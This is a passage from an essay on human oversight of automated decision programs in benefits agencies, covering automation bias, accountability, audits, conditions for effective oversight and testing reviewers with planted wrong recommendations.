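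An explanation can also leave part of the work to the reader. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI's suggestions. Both tasks had right answers that people could work out from the information in front of them, unlike an official's decision about whether caring for a neighbour's children is a good reason to miss an assessment.

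### What people have to answer for

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions, but it matters what they have to justify. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions than if they were accountable for other aspects of the task or for nothing.

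The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. If the flight result also applies in offices, an agency that counts closed files is holding its officials accountable for the wrong thing. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target was worse, because it made case managers accountable for agreeing with the program.

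The experimenters knew the right answers, but a benefits agency seldom hears about its wrongful refusals. Unless someone looks for those refusals, holding officials accountable for accuracy will mostly mean punishing them for mistaken payments, which will make them more likely to refuse claims.

*Computer Says No* (2021) proposes putting decision-makers in direct contact with the people affected by the software's recommendations, which might lead them to examine the recommendations more thoroughly. An official who had to phone claimants before refusing them would probably hear about the hospital. But the calls would take time, and as the early Dutch officials showed, contact with claimants can also let prejudice affect decisions.

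### Changing the official's job

An agency can remove the extra burden on disagreement by asking for a short reason whichever way the official decides. If each reason took a minute, an official who reviews 40 files a day would spend 40 minutes on them, nearly enough time to review another four files. The greenhouse gas experiment gives this idea some support, but it put extra work only on rejection and did not test equal demands. Green notes that researchers still need to evaluate even the existing practice of asking officials to justify overrides. Equal demands may also have a drawback, since the extra work in that experiment protected correct suggestions from rejection as well as wrong ones.

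Audits can be one-sided in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the official rejected 10 of the program's 50 errors along with 19 correct recommendations. An auditor who reads only her 29 overrides will find that she was wrong in about two-thirds of them and may tell her to override less. The 40 errors she missed are among the 971 files where she agreed with the program. A random sample of 100 of those files would contain about four errors, so an agency would have to read many correct decisions to learn much about the wrong ones. A trial is needed to find out whether such audits make officials more careful.

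The evidence for protected time is slightly better. *Computer Says No* cites research by Lyell and Coiera suggesting that people show less automation bias when their mental workload is lower. The pathologists also moved further towards the program's estimates when they had less time. Neither finding shows how many files an official can judge properly in a day. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff numbers and review time to grow with the number of automated decisions, and they accept that this will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope to make by buying such programs.

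Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that when an agency falls behind with its oversight and delays decisions, it should consider presuming that applicants qualify. The consequences of understaffing would then fall on the agency instead of on claimants, who now have to wait. The agency would also make some mistaken payments and might have trouble recovering the money without causing the kind of hardship that Robodebt did. They acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which forms of oversight suit benefits agencies, so their recommendations are mostly informed proposals.

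An agency could also give a named person the power to refuse in a single case or suspend the whole program. An authorisation token would identify who approved a program, but this person could stop it even after others had approved it. Colleen Taylor in Australia and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands both saw what was wrong and reported it in writing, but their organisations carried on. If they had been able to suspend debt collection until someone answered them, they might have prevented a great deal of harm.

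No experiment described so far has tested such a role. Asking whether the named person feels responsible would prove little, as the drone experiment showed. A better test would be to check whether she has ever refused anything, and what happened to the program and to her career afterwards. But she can be wrong, and if she suspends a program that decides better than the staff, claimants will suffer from that too.

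### Conditions for using a program at all

Legislators can require some of these measures, but they first need to say what makes oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions. Applied to the benefits official, they mean that:

- she has enough causal power to change the decision or stop the program;
- she has access to the relevant facts, such as the hospital letter and the program's blind spots;
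- she has enough self-control to act on her own judgement, which is difficult if she is exhausted or rushed;
- she intends to do what oversight is for, and isn't simply trying to meet a target.

Article 14 of the AI Act deals mainly with power and access to information, which a software company can build into its product. Self-control and good intentions depend much more on the agency that employs the official. The conditions are an analysis of what oversight requires and don't establish how to achieve it, but they make a failure easier to locate. For example, a new screen won't help an official who already knows about the letter and is afraid of missing her target.

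In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Tracing means its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their moral responsibility for it.

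Tracking is close to the test for substitution, because both depend on whether a reason such as a hospital stay changes the result. An agency could improve tracking without having an official review each case, by making the program check hospital records before it recommends refusal. The decision would then respond to hospital stays every time, but a person would still be useful for reasons that nobody had anticipated. Tracing requires an official who understands the program, not just one whose name is on a form. An official who doesn't know that the program ignores hospital stays lacks that understanding.

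Judges are independent, trained to give reasons and used to rejecting weak evidence, which may help them oversee the software they use. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) considers what would happen if courts relied on these judges to oversee high-risk decision support under the AI Act. After examining the professional duties, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to the task, Banks concludes that it is too big for them alone. One likely difficulty is that a judge sees cases one at a time. If a program overstates a group's risk by a few percentage points, each score may look reasonable, and only someone who compares thousands of them will notice.

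#### Justifying the program in public

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would make agencies justify a program before they adopt it instead of relying on overseers as the main protection. Green thinks society should ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, so the agency first has to show that its use is not one of them. It then has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the program is. If the decision needs little discretion and the program has done well in rigorous, open tests, software can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the program is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, Green would keep human decisions unless careful research shows that the program improves them.

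Officials need a lot of discretion to apply a rule that excuses claimants with a "good reason", so the agency would need evidence that they decide better with even an accurate benefits program than without it. Green suggests running quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then testing the officials themselves, and continuing to monitor them once the program is in use. None of the policies he reviewed required tests of people and algorithms together before deployment.

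Finally, the agency would publish its justification and could not use the program until the public or an elected body approved it. For city governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to report publicly on surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a process like the one for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its response to them.

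These precedents show that governments can run such a process, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions about software. Robodebt's proposal went to cabinet with the false statement that no change in the law was needed, and a published justification could have repeated it. Publication would at least have given welfare lawyers a chance to object before the first debt notice went out. The process also takes time, and in the meantime the existing officials keep deciding claims, which they may do worse than the program would.

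The people with most at stake may find it hardest to take part. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that 30 days for public comment may be too short when a system has taken years to develop. They want agencies to pay claimants for helping to oversee programs and to give them technical support. They also want a body that claimants can join to have the power to demand information from the agency and its contractors. They would involve claimants from the start, when the agency is still deciding whether it needs AI. At that stage, claimants might mention that people miss assessments because they are in hospital.

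They also want someone to correct faults at their source. If a program regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, staff with more authority should change it so that officials don't have to override it for each patient. Otherwise a patient's care depends on whether her official notices the problem.

### Finding out whether anyone is checking

People can comply with all of these safeguards without exercising judgement. An official who must decide before seeing the recommendation can enter "refuse" on every file to get to the next screen. She can paste the same reason into each form, and the person with the power to suspend the program can sign a monthly statement that she saw no need to suspend it. A city council can approve a justification it hasn't read, and managers can then treat that approval as settling every later question about the program.

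The objection holds against any rule that people can satisfy just by completing a step. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests of whether oversight works, which take more resources and depend on the setting. Regulators also have to decide when to repeat a test, since a new version of the program or a heavier caseload could invalidate the old result.

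The agency can run such a test by putting files with deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A benefits agency would have to invent the files or intercept the decisions before they reached a claimant.

Suppose an agency plants 200 wrong recommendations in the files its reviewers check, and they catch 30, or 15%. If the 200 are a fair sample, the true catch rate is probably between about 11% and 21%. The agency could still have perfect documents, which truthfully record that every official attended a course on automation bias, that the override button works, and that a named person reviewed all 200 files. An inspector who checked only the documents would find that the agency had fulfilled its duty, even though its reviewers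 missed 170 of the 200 errors.

The catch rate also helps to show whether the review is worth having. By the earlier calculation, if the program is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, reviewers who reject 2% of correct recommendations must catch 38% of the errors to break even. Reviewers who catch only 15% would add more errors than they removed. If the program made 200 errors, the break-even rate would be only 8%, so the same reviewers would remove more errors than they added. The agency therefore also needs to include correct recommendations in the test, to measure how often reviewers reject them.

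Seeding files with different types of error shows more about what reviewers check. Imagine that 100 seeded files contain a plain mistake, such as a wrong date of birth, and another 100 contain a good reason that the program ignores, such as a hospital letter. If reviewers catch 28 of the wrong dates and only two of the letters, they are mainly checking the program's data. Retraining them to look for typing errors would raise the overall detection rate but do almost nothing for people in hospital.

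Some cases have no agreed right answer, such as that of the claimant who was looking after a neighbour's children during a fire. The agency can still test for substitution in these cases by giving half the officials the file with her explanation and the other half the same file without it. If the explanation makes no difference to their decisions, the agency can ask why, without having to rule that every such claimant should be paid.

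A test like this takes fairly little staff time. At ten and a half minutes a file, officials would spend 35 hours on 200 files, plus the time needed to write them. The test is better suited to judging the whole arrangement than individual staff. With 20 officials, each would see only ten seeded errors, too few to tell a careless official from an unlucky one. Officials should also know that the agency runs such tests, even if they don't know which files are tests, because they may reasonably resent being tested in secret.

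Managers can turn these tests into a formality too, by planting obvious mistakes or telling staff when to expect them. Having someone outside the agency write the test files and change them each time could make that harder. The agency should also spread the files over the year. Officials who expect mistakes are likely to look harder for them, so a single test week would make the agency's normal work look better than it is.

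Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff in public-benefits agencies investigate when officials suddenly override a program less often. The program may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking its output. Regular testing with errors planted on purpose would also help staff tell which. If officials catch as many planted errors as before, the program has probably improved. If their catch rate has fallen, say from 40% to 15%, the agency should look at the caseload and targets before it orders another training course.

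Seeded errors can only cover reasons that somebody thought to include, so an agency would still need to read a sample of real refusals and speak to some of the people it refused. If reviewers still catch only 15% of the seeded errors after the agency has reduced their caseload and put the hospital letter at the top of the screen, the agency can no longer cite their review as protection for claimants. On Green's approach, it would have to justify the program without relying on the reviewers, or stop using it.
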